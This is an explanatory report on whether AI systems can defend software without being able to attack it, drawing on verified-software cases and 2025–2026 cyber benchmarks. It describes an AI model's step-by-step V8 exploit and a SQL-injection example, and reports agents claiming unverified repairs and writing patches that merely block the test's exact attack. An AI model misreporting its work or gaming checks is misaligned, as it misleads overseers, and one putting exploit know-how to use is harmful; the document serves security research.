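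*Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis* (Schneier, 1999) describes a client of Schneier's company who wanted his own encryption algorithm and called himself a designer rather than an analyst. The company broke his algorithm in a day. He fixed it, and they broke it in two days. They broke the third version too, but the fourth survived the 40 hours that the contract paid for, and the client left happy. Schneier thinks he was in a way worse off than at the start, because the cipher's flaws were no longer obvious and he now had a report that made it look sound. A review of this kind, he says, can prove that a cipher is insecure but never that it is secure. Repeated breaking and fixing does produce good systems, but only after far more work by far more people.

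Sixteen years later, Schneier (2015), in *Amateurs Produce Amateur Cryptography*, reported an analysis of a home-made algorithm in a protocol for smart electricity grids. The analysts could recover its secret key with 13 queries, or with 4 queries and about 34 million simple operations. Another attack needed one genuine message and, on average, 144 further verification attempts. An attacker could learn the key a little at a time from whether a device accepted or rejected each message, much as one can learn the crashing number from the general verifier.

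Cryptography thus supports both sides of the dilemma, depending on whether there is a proof. If an AI builds a defence and reports that it cannot break in, that is weak evidence that the defence is secure, because the AI may be a poor attacker. The evidence would be stronger if the AI were good at breaking other systems, but then it would be the dangerous attacker its owners hoped to avoid. If the AI instead supplies a proof that a small checker accepts, its record as a codebreaker is irrelevant.

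### Which abilities imply which

A general verifier can be used to find flaws and, if it accepts any specification, to find exploits too. The converse holds only for a flaw finder that never misses a flaw. Hadzilacos notes that whoever can solve a search problem can solve the corresponding decision problem, since if a reliable search finds nothing, there is nothing to find. An ordinary flaw finder, human or machine, misses some flaws, so it can be an excellent attacker and still be unable to certify even one program.

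Secure construction implies neither. The programmer who added the bounds check could not find 46,131, and the inventor of the one-time pad could not read messages encrypted with it without the key. These examples refute the fourth premise as a claim of logic, because they show that a builder can rule out a kind of vulnerability without being able to find one. The premise survives for an AI that has to certify legacy software without changing it, since the better it does this, the closer it comes to the general verifier.

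An AI that is very good at finding proofs is an intermediate case and harder to classify. It might use that skill only on programs it has designed to be provable. If the skill also works on other people's code, an attacker can wrap that code and see where the AI stops finding proofs, as with the tool that returns "don't know". Complexity theory does not determine how well the skill transfers, or what else a neural network learns while learning to write proofs. An AI that learned to program from existing code and bug reports may know a good deal about attacks that its job never required.

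## What happened to systems that were proved secure

The repaired appointment program is a few lines long, and its proof takes three steps. Researchers have also proved theorems about software that people depend on, including an operating-system kernel, a compiler, several distributed systems and the protocol that protects most home wireless networks. Other people then tested or attacked this software. These cases show how much attacking skill the builders needed and what an attacker could still do to the finished systems.

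### The seL4 kernel

A *kernel* is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a flaw in it can undermine everything else on the machine. seL4 is a very small kernel that leaves jobs such as running device drivers to ordinary programs. Van Merwijk cited it as the product of skills quite unlike hacking. It has 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembler, a language close to the processor's own instructions (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009, *seL4*).

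The developers proved that the kernel's C code does only what a specification allows. They first wrote a prototype in the programming language Haskell, which a tool translated into the notation of the proof assistant Isabelle. They proved that this detailed design meets a shorter, more abstract specification, and then that the C code meets the detailed design, so the C code also meets the abstract specification. The abstract specification might require only that the kernel run some program that is ready, while the detailed design specifies how the kernel searches for one. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or enters an endless loop, and no program can subvert it with a malformed request.

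The kernel took about 2.2 person-years to design and write, and the proof took about 20. Nine of those went into tools and groundwork, and Klein and colleagues expected a proof for a similar new kernel to take six. The proof was 200,000 lines long, which Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimates would fill roughly 3,500 printed pages.

Before the proof of the C code began in earnest, student projects and an adaptation to another processor had revealed 16 defects in the code. The proof revealed 144 more. Heiser (2009), one of the kernel's developers, also counts about 150 bugs in the design and another 150 in the specification. Most of the mistakes in the C code were simple. For example, one hardware component returns 0xFF when no interrupt is active, but in one place the code tested for the wrong value. Many of these simple mistakes could still have crashed the kernel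 or created a vulnerability.

The engineers found these mistakes by trying to prove the code correct, without having to work out how anyone might attack it. This supports the view that building secure systems doesn't require skill at attacking them. But it also shows that trying to prove code correct can be a productive way to find flaws, more so than Clarke and colleagues' remark about older handwritten proofs suggests. The seL4 team could rewrite code that was hard to prove correct, and they made 54 changes to the C code just to make the proof easier. An AI using the same skill to find flaws in someone else's program would lack that advantage.

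In 2009 the theorem assumed that the compiler, assembler code, hardware and cache management were correct, and it did not cover about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. Later work removed some of these assumptions. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers, reports that on one family of processors the proof now extends to the binary code that the machine runs. The developers also proved that, in a suitably configured system, no component can read or change another's data without permission.

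The proof about reading doesn't cover *timing channels*, which are leaks through how long things take. Suppose a clinic's server runs an encryption program beside an untrusted program, and they share a cache, a small, fast memory. The untrusted program fills the cache with its own data, waits for the encryption program to run, and times how long its data takes to read back. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the encryption program used, and that may depend on its secret key. The untrusted program has read only memory it was allowed to read, so the theorem is still true. The slides *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019) list timing channels among the proof's remaining limitations, along with the unverified start-up code and an abstract model of the caches. Nobody had to discover this gap in seL4, because cryptographers had been publishing timing attacks since the 1990s, though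 someone thinking like an attacker had to come up with the first one.

### A red team and a helicopter

The American defence research agency DARPA tested verified software against hired attackers in a programme called HACMS. *The HACMS program*, by Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), who managed the programme, reports that a "Red Team" of professional penetration testers first spent six weeks with each unmodified vehicle, its documents and its source code, and found serious vulnerabilities in every one. They could connect to a small quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and then fly the quadcopter themselves. They also gained enough control of the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter big enough for two pilots, to crash it or send it wherever they liked.

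The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, partly in new programming languages that rule out certain mistakes. They proved that attacks which corrupt memory cannot work on it, and that it drops any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials. They also proved that it eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it, so its security does not come from ignoring all messages. A jammer can still stop messages from arriving. After 16 months, the Red Team got another six weeks with the quadcopter and its source code, and could not break into it wirelessly. The rules barred physical attacks and attacks on the hardware.

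This version of the quadcopter ran a different small operating system, but the researchers later put seL4 on the helicopter's mission computer. Fisher explains in *Formal Methods at Scale* that they divided that computer into two partitions. One ran the security-critical code, including the code that communicates with the ground and with the separate flight computer. The other ran the camera software on ordinary Linux. The developers gave the Red Team complete control of the Linux partition, as if an attack on it had already succeeded. In February 2017, the camera software and a virus on a USB stick attacked the helicopter in mid-air with a safety pilot on board. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew its course and the pilot never touched the controls.

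A failed attack is weak evidence of security, as Schneier's client with the 40-hour review learned. HACMS provides better evidence than that review, because the same team had broken the earlier versions in the same time and the later ones had proofs. It is still little evidence of security against an attacker much more capable than human professionals with six weeks to work.

The helicopter project also suggests that defenders can protect legacy software without finding its flaws. Nobody on the project searched the camera's Linux system for flaws. The developers expected it to have some and made sure that they wouldn't matter. They call the method a "seismic security retrofit", after the strengthening of old buildings against earthquakes. Engineers first move the old software unchanged into a virtual machine on top of seL4. This step alone adds no security. They then split the software into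 isolated parts with limited connections between them, and rewrite only the most important parts. Boeing engineers who were not verification experts did most of this work on the helicopter.

An AI could therefore protect some legacy systems without being able to break them. How many depends on what the old software does. At worst, a hijacked camera sends false data to the mission software, which checks whatever it receives. The clinic's login program is harder to isolate because its job is to open patients' records, and a flaw like the one in the password box would still open them. seL4's developers acknowledge that their method is less useful when security depends on too many components or on components that are too large. They had also not yet connected their theorems about the kernel to a formal proof that the whole helicopter was secure.

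### A compiler and three distributed systems

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a processor can run. A mistake in this translation can add a vulnerability to a program whose source code was correctly proved secure. Xavier Leroy's CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the translated program behaves as the original allows.

Researchers at the University of Utah tested CompCert with Csmith, a tool they built that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. They found hundreds of bugs in widely used compilers. They also found a few in CompCert, but in parts that the proof did not yet cover, such as the code that reads in the source text. They found none in its verified optimisation stages, where other compilers often went wrong.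 The testing took expertise in compilers and a lot of computing time, but nobody had to exploit anything.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar by reviewing and testing their code. All three are verified *distributed systems*, programs that run on several computers which have to stay in agreement. Some of the bugs could crash servers or make them return wrong results, and others undermined the guarantees that verification was supposed to give.

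All the bugs were at the interfaces of verified components, namely in the specification, in auxiliary tools and in the "shim layer", the ordinary code that connects a verified program to the operating system (paper quoted by Faria, 2017, in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers). The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves, although they looked specifically for them in a study that took more than eight months.

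Lecture notes from MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems* point out that these programs rely on an unverified operating system to send their messages, and that a specification can require too little. Suppose the clinic's server accepts requests for repeat prescriptions, and the network delivers one request twice. If the specification requires only that the server carry out every request it receives, a server that issues two prescriptions meets it, and the proof succeeds. Finding this mistake takes some familiarity with networks and a habit of asking what the patient wanted.

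Some software has a specification but no proof that the code follows it. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, a post by the testing company Antithesis, describes bugs in programs that implement Raft, a protocol with a formal specification. Programmers, whether human or AI, had to turn that specification into code, and the code is only as sound as their assumptions. These bugs are not evidence against secure construction, because the programs lacked the kind of proof that the seL4 team produced for its code.

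### Two protocols

The Needham–Schroeder protocol of 1978 was supposed to let two people on a network, say Alice and Bob, confirm each other's identity. Each has a public key that anyone can use to encrypt messages that only the key's owner can read.

1. Alice sends Bob her name and a random number, encrypted for Bob.
2. Bob replies with her number and a new one of his own, encrypted for Alice.
3. Alice returns Bob's number, encrypted for Bob.

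Only Alice could have read Bob's number, so Bob concludes that he is talking to her. In the 1980s researchers analysed the protocol in a formal logic and found that it worked as intended, but their logic assumed that the participants were honest.

Gavin Lowe dropped that assumption when he gave the protocol to a model checker in the 1990s. In the attack it found, Alice starts a conversation with a dishonest user, Mallory. Mallory decrypts her opening message, encrypts it again for Bob and sends it on, posing as Alice. Bob encrypts his reply for Alice, so Mallory cannot read it, but he passes it on to her as his own. Alice decrypts it and returns the number inside it, encrypted for Mallory. Mallory decrypts the number and sends it to Bob, who now believes that Mallory is Alice.

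Lowe repaired the protocol by having Bob include his own name in his reply. Alice, who expects to hear from Mallory, sees Bob's name and stops. Lowe ran the same model checker on the repaired version, and it found no attack. The tool did the searching both times, and Lowe contributed to finding the attack by suspecting that a legitimate user might cheat.

In WPA2, the standard that secures most home Wi-Fi, a phone and a router agree on a fresh encryption key through a four-message handshake. Researchers had proved that the handshake keeps this key secret. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack that works despite the proof. The phone starts using the key when it receives the third message, which the router resends if it gets no reply. Many devices then reinstalled the same key and reset a counter that should never repeat while the key is in use. An attacker who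 blocks the phone's reply can force this reset, so that the phone encrypts new data with the same key and counter values it used for old data. Like using a one-time pad twice, this can reveal what the messages contain.

In KRACK, the attacker never learns the key, so the theorem remained true. The people who proved it had not modelled when a device installs the key. Vanhoef says he was reading networking code for another project when he wondered what would happen if the function that installs a key ran twice. Of these cases, KRACK is the clearest example of a failure that took an attacker's skill to find.

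### Where the failures were

The failures in these cases came from things that the theorems did not cover, and nobody refuted the theorems themselves. *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) distinguishes between the properties that people want a system to have, its specification, its implementation and the reality in which it runs. seL4's proof shows that the implementation matches the specification. The duplicate prescription happened because the specification did not match what people wanted, and the cache leaked because the proof's model of a computer did not match a real one. Most of the bugs in CompCert and in the shim layers were in code that never had a proof.

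The WPA2 handshake had been proved secure, but devices that used it still needed a patch. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by the software company Galois, which designed languages for the HACMS quadcopter, therefore goes too far when it calls proving a system correct "the last patch you need". It is right that proofs eliminate entire classes of vulnerabilities.

Case reports like these can show where verified systems fail, but not how often. Researchers have good reason to report a broken proof because it is surprising. No one publishes a report when a verified system works for years, or when a criminal breaks one and keeps it secret. People may also find flaws around proofs because that is where they look. Fonseca and colleagues' long search of the protocols counts against this explanation, and so does Csmith, which tested CompCert's verified and unverified parts together.

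These cases also don't settle whether proof is the best use of a defender's time. Fonseca and colleagues note that unverified distributed systems had many known protocol bugs, in sharp contrast to the verified ones. Jones (2017), replying to Faria on the same mailing list, objects that the fair comparison is with systems checked by other methods at the same cost. This objection matters a great deal to a company with a fixed budget, but less for the dilemma, because there an AI supplies the defender's labour cheaply and the attacker is so able that one remaining flaw may be enough.

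### Whether specifications need knowledge of attacks

The kernel's proof suggests that writing a specification often doesn't take an attacker's skill, because the specification doesn't have to anticipate attacks. In Klein and colleagues' model, a program can do anything to the memory it has access to, so the proof covers harmless, buggy and malicious programs without listing what a malicious one might try. The later theorem about changing data similarly limits what a component can change, whatever the component does. The person writing such a rule has to know who should have access to what, but doesn't need to know anything about exploits.

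Designers can also assume the worst about a component instead of working out how it might fail. The HACMS team did this when they treated the camera's partition as compromised. But nobody can assume the worst about everything, because no program can keep a secret on a processor that might do anything. A designer has to rule out some kinds of misbehaviour, and knowing about attacks helps in deciding which. Someone who had never heard of timing attacks would leave time out of the model and not realise that anything was missing. The HACMS researchers relied on the Red Team partly to uncover assumptions they had missed.

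Much of this knowledge is general and public. Textbooks cover the risks from timing, repeated messages and dishonest insiders, and a designer can allow for all of them without being able to break into any real system. Recovering a key from a particular server takes much more than knowing that caches leak. Learning about these risks would not make an AI much more dangerous.

New kinds of attack are harder to defend against. Timing attacks were in no catalogue until someone thought of them, so a designer who wanted to guard against them before then would have had to invent them. An AI that could foresee every new kind of leak would be a formidable attack researcher, while one that couldn't would build defences that hold only until somebody discovers a kind it missed. The dilemma still applies, then, to discovering new kinds of attack, but not to searching for individual flaws.

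Proofs also make assumptions explicit. seL4's developers count this as a benefit, because engineers can see which unverified code most needs testing. An attacker can use the same assumptions to decide where to look, and an AI that wrote the proof already has them.

### The dispute over verification for AI safety

These cases are part of a larger dispute about whether formal verification could make advanced AI safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a family of methods with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI's outputs would affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the outputs will stay within the specification if the model is right. Dalrymple, known as davidad, directed Britain's Safeguarded AI programme, and his co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro.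 Hatfield-Dodds and another critic, Andrew Dickson, think advocates of such proposals promise far too much. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers both.

Engineers verified the internal design of the software for the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Dickson points out that they proved nothing about the landing itself, which a defective transistor could have ruined. Hatfield-Dodds adds that a world model doesn't solve this, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality.

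The defenders respond that a model doesn't have to be exact, only *sound*, meaning that everything it claims is true, even if the claims are vague. A model that only puts a temperature below 50 degrees can still be useful. The seL4 proof used this approach successfully by assuming that programs may do anything. But the WPA2 proof shows how easily a model can leave something out. The defenders would also add a monitor that compares events with the model's predictions and hands control to a cautious backup system when they differ. This should work for an overheating pump, but it would not help against an eavesdropper who changes nothing that the monitor measures.

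Dickson accuses advocates of provably safe AI of promising failure rates of zero for complex systems in the physical world. Martinez Suñe replies that the guaranteed safe AI framework doesn't depend on a zero failure rate, and that a specification may include probabilities. An engineer might prove that a component has at most a 1% chance of overheating. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* does allow for probabilities, but Dickson's criticism applies to Tegmark and Omohundro's earlier paper, which relies on some things being provably impossible.

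A probability of failure means less against an attacker, who can choose the circumstances. If a login form fails on 1% of ordinary passwords, he will type one of those. A security proof can account for this if its model leaves the attacker's choices open and its bound holds for all of them, not just on average over typical inputs.

Hatfield-Dodds says that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. The defenders mostly agree and would instead verify what the AI produces, as in Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme for programs that carry proofs.

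An untrusted AI could still exploit whatever the specification leaves out, for instance by giving the clinic a login program whose response times reveal the passwords. The response suggests requiring a proof that the solution is unique, so that the AI can only supply that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. This could work for a question with one right answer, but there are countless correct login programs, so the clinic would have to use the response's weaker version, which limits how much choice the AI has.

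**Biology.** Tegmark and Omohundro had suggested that machines which synthesise DNA should operate only with a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that deciding which DNA is safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replies that he never meant the machine to decide. A safety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. This is still secure construction, but it replaces an impossible specification with an easier one. The board can still approve something dangerous, and scientists can't use harmless sequences that it hasn't yet approved.

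Dickson asks how anyone could know that the machine they are using is the one the proof describes, with no hidden changes to its circuits. The response proposes linking proofs to particular machines cryptographically, but concedes that people would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware. The seL4 and HACMS teams similarly assumed that the hardware was correct. The response also limits its claims to AI systems that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles, which is sensible but excludes some of the attackers that people worry about most.

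**Help from AI.** Dickson grants that AI will help with proofs but expects modelling and specification to remain the bottleneck until AI is already too dangerous. The response cites a rise from 26% to 63% in one year on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems, and predicts that AI assistants will help people write models too. Progress on proofs since then has favoured the optimists. Galois reports that AI systems have turned modern proofs by Fields medallists into a form that machines can check. Progress on specifications is harder to judge, because no proof checker can test whether a specification is the right one.

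The two camps are closest on ordinary software, which is the dilemma's main subject. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to develop verified tools, but denies that this could replace other work on AI safety. The response argues that an AI which finds bugs helps attackers as much as defenders, whereas verified software might mean defenders no longer have to keep finding bugs before attackers do. It overstates the record when it says that HACMS showed how to eliminate all exploitable bugs. According to the developers, much of the vehicles' software had no proofs, and the helicopter's camera system almost certainly still had bugs.

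The response expresses the hope that AI will work out specifications for legacy software from its existing code and tests. At the clinic, this would mean inferring what the login form is supposed to do from what it does. The old program opens the records to anyone who types `' OR '1'='1`, so an accurate summary of its behaviour would list that as a way to log in. A person or an AI would have to recognise this as a flaw before anyone proved that the new program behaves the same way.

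## Tests that compare finding, exploiting and repairing in the same AI models

An AI might prove a new program secure without being able to break into anyone's computer, but to protect legacy software it usually has to find flaws and repair them. The dilemma's fifth premise is that an AI that can find flaws needs little extra skill to exploit them. Researchers can check this by having several AI models find, exploit and repair flaws, then comparing their scores. If the abilities always occur together, the models that are best at repairing should also be best at exploiting. The most useful tests use the same flaws for every job, because otherwise a model may seem better at one job only because its flaws were easier.

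### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA held a two-year contest for systems that use AI to find and patch vulnerabilities on their own. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven finalists' systems searched 54 million lines of code and together found 54 of these flaws and patched 43. They patched 68% of the planted flaws, or 80% of the ones they found.

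In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 22 of 59 planted flaws and patched 15, according to slides from the contest, known as AIxCC. Most of the improvement over the year was in finding flaws. The share they found rose from 37% to 86%, while the share of found flaws that they also patched rose from 68% to 80%.

The finalists' systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reports that they patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs and none of the six in C programs, so a system can find a flaw and still fail to repair it. But the programme's manager, Andrew Carney, saw signs that finding a flaw may help a system write a patch where other ways of generating code struggle.

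These totals combine the work of seven teams, so they don't show how the abilities compare within any one AI. The contest also had no exploitation stage. To prove a flaw existed, a team only had to supply an input that made the program crash.

### BountyBench

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested eight AI agents on three separate tasks, using the same 40 vulnerabilities. Companies had paid people between $10 and $30,485 for reporting each one. Each agent combined a language model with a *harness*, the software that lets the model read files, run commands and see the results.

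One of the flaws was in Lunary, a platform for AI developers. When a logged-in user tried to delete a project, the program didn't check whether the project belonged to that user's organisation. For the *Exploit* job, an agent received a description of the flaw and had to delete somebody else's project. For *Patch*, it received details of the flaw and had to fix the code. One agent added a check that the project and the user belonged to the same organisation. *Detect* tests finding and exploiting together, because the agent received no description and had to find a flaw itself, then write an exploit that worked on the current program but failed on a patched one.

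| Model and harness | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| o3, Codex CLI | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| o4-mini, Codex CLI | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking, custom | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4.1, custom | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, custom | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, custom | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
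| o3, custom | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |

Much of the gap between attack and defence may come from the harness. OpenAI's o4-mini looks like the AI the dilemma's critics hope for, because it repairs nine flaws in ten and can exploit only a third of them. But OpenAI's o3 patched 90% of the flaws in one harness and 35% in another. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Claude Code and Codex CLI, which are built for programmers, have file-editing tools that help with patches and do little for exploits.

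The scores support this suspicion. Across all eight agents, the exploit and patch scores are almost uncorrelated, at about 0.1. Among the five agents that share the custom harness, the correlation is about 0.8, so the better attackers were mostly the better repairers too. Five agents are too few to settle the matter, but they show how a difference in tools can hide an ability that the models have in common.

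### The 2026 benchmarks

The models tested in BountyBench are now old, and newer tests use many more flaws. In *CyberGym* (2025), agents received a written description of a known flaw and the program's code, and had to produce an input that triggers the flaw. The best agent succeeded on about 20% of 1,507 flaws. Two benchmarks from 2026 draw partly on the same collection.

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on finding and repairing 920 software flaws. In the easier setting, the agent gets an input that crashes the program, along with a log of the crash, and has to write a patch. In the harder setting, it gets only the code and has to find a flaw, write an input that triggers a crash, and repair the flaw. The median program has about 613,000 lines of code, and the median correct patch changes seven of them.

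*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests exploitation. Each agent started with an input that triggers a flaw and had to turn it into an exploit that runs code of the agent's choosing. The agent could read a secret text, or flag, only by taking control in this way. Of the 898 flaws, 520 are in ordinary programs, and most of those come from OSS-Fuzz, the Google bug-hunting service that also supplied the flaws for CyberGym-E2E. The rest are in the Linux kernel and in V8, the part of Chromium-based browsers that runs JavaScript.

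Three models took both tests. The exploit column covers only the 520 flaws in ordinary programs, which most resemble those in CyberGym-E2E.

| Model | Patches a flaw, given a crash | Finds a flaw and causes a crash | Finds and patches a flaw | Turns a crash into an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 7.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% | 1.9% |

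*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) warns that benchmarks do not share a common scale and do not measure the risk of real incidents. The highest possible exploit score is also unknown, because some crashes cannot lead to an exploit, whatever the attacker's skill. Across all their runs, Wang and colleagues recorded successful exploits for 239 of the 898 flaws. GPT-5.4 exploited 54, so even if only those 239 were exploitable, it succeeded with less than a quarter of them.

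The three models are nearly equal at patching, but GPT-5.4 exploited more than three times as many flaws as either of the others. Its ability to find flaws doesn't fully explain this lead. Claude Opus 4.6 costs more to run, and Shi and colleagues had limited each attempt to $10. Without the limit, it found a flaw in 66.3% of the programs, almost as many as GPT-5.4 had within the limit, but it still exploited far fewer. For these models, the fifth premise is wrong about how much extra skill exploitation takes.

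One of GPT-5.4's successes shows what the extra skill involves. The model started with a five-line input that crashed a debugging version of V8 but caused only a harmless error in the ordinary version. It worked out which feature of the input triggered the flaw and changed the input until the ordinary version read past the end of an object in memory. It used this to learn where things were stored, built a fake object that let it read any address, and then made V8 run a program that printed the flag. Someone who only wanted to repair the flaw could have skipped nearly all of this work.

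### How long the gap lasted

Newer models have narrowed the gap. GPT-5.5 exploited 120 of the 898 flaws. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to a limited group of organisations in April 2026, exploited 157, ten times as many as Claude Opus 4.6 did. When the researchers allowed up to six hours for each flaw, Opus made almost all its progress within half an hour, while Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits well after two hours. Models could repair most known flaws before they could exploit many, but defenders would have had only a short time to use that advantage.

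In the strongest models, finding and exploiting flaws also seem to help each other. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, 69 of them through a flaw other than the one it had been given. GPT-5.5 did the same for 90 of its 210 flags. Usually the agent noticed a more useful flaw nearby while studying the original. Occasionally it decided that the original was no use to an attacker and searched for a new one.

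Most of these exploits worked only because the researchers had switched off standard defences, such as placing code and data at random addresses. When they switched the defences back on and repeated the successful runs, Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. These defences work without anyone having to find the individual flaws, like the general measures that van Merwijk exempted from his symmetry thesis, but they reduced the number of successful attacks without ruling them out.

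A gap between two scores also doesn't show that either ability could exist alone. Pupils usually do better at arithmetic than at algebra, but they still need arithmetic to learn algebra. The models in these tests all learned to program from broad collections of text and code, and the researchers compared their abilities without removing any of them. The results show that an AI can be much better at repairing than at exploiting, but not that further progress in repairing would leave its ability to exploit unchanged.

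### Smart contracts

Commercial coding agents were better at patching than at exploiting on BountyBench, but another benchmark had the opposite result. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a test of how well agents detect, patch and exploit serious flaws in *smart contracts*, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money according to fixed rules. Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security* lists the best scores at the benchmark's launch in February. Claude Opus 4.6 detected 45.6% of the flaws, while GPT-5.3-Codex patched 41.5% and exploited 72.2%.

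Cantina, a security company, concludes that exploitation is ahead of detection and repair. The evidence for this is thin, because the detection score covers 120 flaws, the patching score 45 and the exploitation score only 24. OpenZeppelin (2026) also reviewed the data and reported that at least four of the supposedly severe flaws cannot be exploited in practice. Still, smart contracts may well favor attackers, because an exploit consists of a few transactions and an agent doesn't have to work out how a large program arranges its memory.

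Whether exploiting or repairing is harder therefore depends on the kind of software, the harness and the choice of flaws. Finding flaws is more consistently difficult. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) quotes the benchmark's conclusion that discovery is the main bottleneck, and Shi and colleagues found the same for C programs. Anyone who wants an AI to defend legacy software has good reason to improve its ability to find flaws, which is also the ability attackers need first.

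It is less clear whether defenders also need to exploit flaws. *ExploitBench* (2026) argues that security teams follow the same steps as attackers when they judge how serious a flaw is and decide which patches are urgent. This is true of a team with more reports than it can handle. But if patches become reliable and easy enough to produce, the team could repair every flaw without first proving which ones are dangerous, and would need fewer exploits.

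### Refusals and early stopping

A low attack score can mean that a model is unable to attack, or only that it declined or gave up. In BountyBench, o3 refused on safety grounds 14.1% of the time in Codex CLI but only 0.37% in the custom harness. Zhang and colleagues think the wording of the instructions may explain this, since their own prompt presented the agent as a security expert working on a bug bounty. Unwillingness to attack may therefore account for some of the difference between the exploit and patch scores in Codex CLI.

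Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by running their main tests with the companies' safety filters off, but models can also learn to refuse during training. GPT-5.4 still declined 36 times. Claude Opus 4.7 exploited seven flaws, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, and in its recorded runs it often stopped early after deciding that a flaw was not exploitable. A more persistent prompt might have produced a higher score.

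With OpenAI's default filters on and ordinary prompts, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits. The filters blocked 88.2% of its attempts before it had used any tools. Without the filters, the same model had exploited 120 flaws. Safeguards can therefore hide a model's ability to attack. Someone who tested only the filtered version would have concluded that GPT-5.5 could patch flaws but not exploit them, a combination the dilemma says is impossible.

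### When a repair passes its tests

Patching scores can also be too high. Testers usually apply the patch, replay the original attack and run the program's own tests. If the attack fails and the tests pass, they count the patch as correct. But suppose an AI repairs the clinic's login form by making it reject the exact text `' OR '1'='1`. The replayed attack fails and patients can still log in, so the patch passes, but an attacker who types `' OR '2'='2` still gets in.

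Shi and colleagues found a small number of patches like this, which added a check where the program crashed but left the underlying mistake alone. In some failed runs, agents claimed to have repaired a flaw without checking that they had. People make incomplete repairs too, and the agents in CyberGym exposed 18 past patches that had not fully solved the problem.

A patch can also break something that the tests don't cover. *PatchBench* (2026) compares how a patched program and a correctly repaired version behave on harmless inputs. It tested 11 agents, including the top three from the AI Cyber Challenge, and found that their patches frequently changed how the program handled valid inputs. Memorisation is also a critical problem, according to the paper, because the fix for a public flaw may be in a model's training data. Shi and colleagues checked for memorisation by comparing results on flaws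 that became public before and after a model's training data ended, and found no significant difference. However, they tested finding and repairing together, so the comparison could miss memorised patches for flaws that the agent didn't find.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) planted new flaws in real programs for *CWE-bench*, the strictest recent test of defence. They told agents who might attack each program, but not what was wrong or how many places needed repair. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 67.1% of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 64.2%. Twenty of the 250 tasks were not solved by any agent. Flaws in logins and sessions, which control who gets into a program, were among the hardest.

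These scores are good for routine maintenance but far from perfect security. If a program has ten weaknesses of this kind, and an AI has an independent 67% chance of repairing each one, it will repair all ten only about 2% of the time. An equally skilled attacker, with the same chance of finding each weakness, will almost always find at least one.

In CyberGym-E2E, GPT-5.4 found and repaired at least one flaw in 65.9% of the programs, but it also removed the flaw the researchers already knew about in only 22.2% of them. An attacker can use whichever flaw he finds. The task did not require agents to look for more than one flaw, so these figures probably understate how thorough GPT-5.4 could be.

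### Fort's test of smaller models

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it published details of several old flaws that the model had found in widely used software. Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE then gave some of the same code to small, cheap models. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models tested recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. Fort concludes that the advantage lies more in the system around a model than in the model. AISLE runs such a system, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

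Fort gave the models the one function that contained the flaw, so they did not have to search FreeBSD for it. He also told them that the function handled data from the network and that a certain length value came from the incoming message. The function copied the data into a fixed-size space without checking this length. A reader quoted in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compares the task to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack. Fort says he did not test discovery in a whole codebase.

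Searching is harder partly because there is much more code to read, and partly because of false alarms. Suppose a codebase has 100,000 functions and one of them has a serious flaw. A model that always recognises the flaw, but also wrongly reports 1% of the sound functions, produces about 1,000 false alarms, and somebody then has to find the one true report among them.

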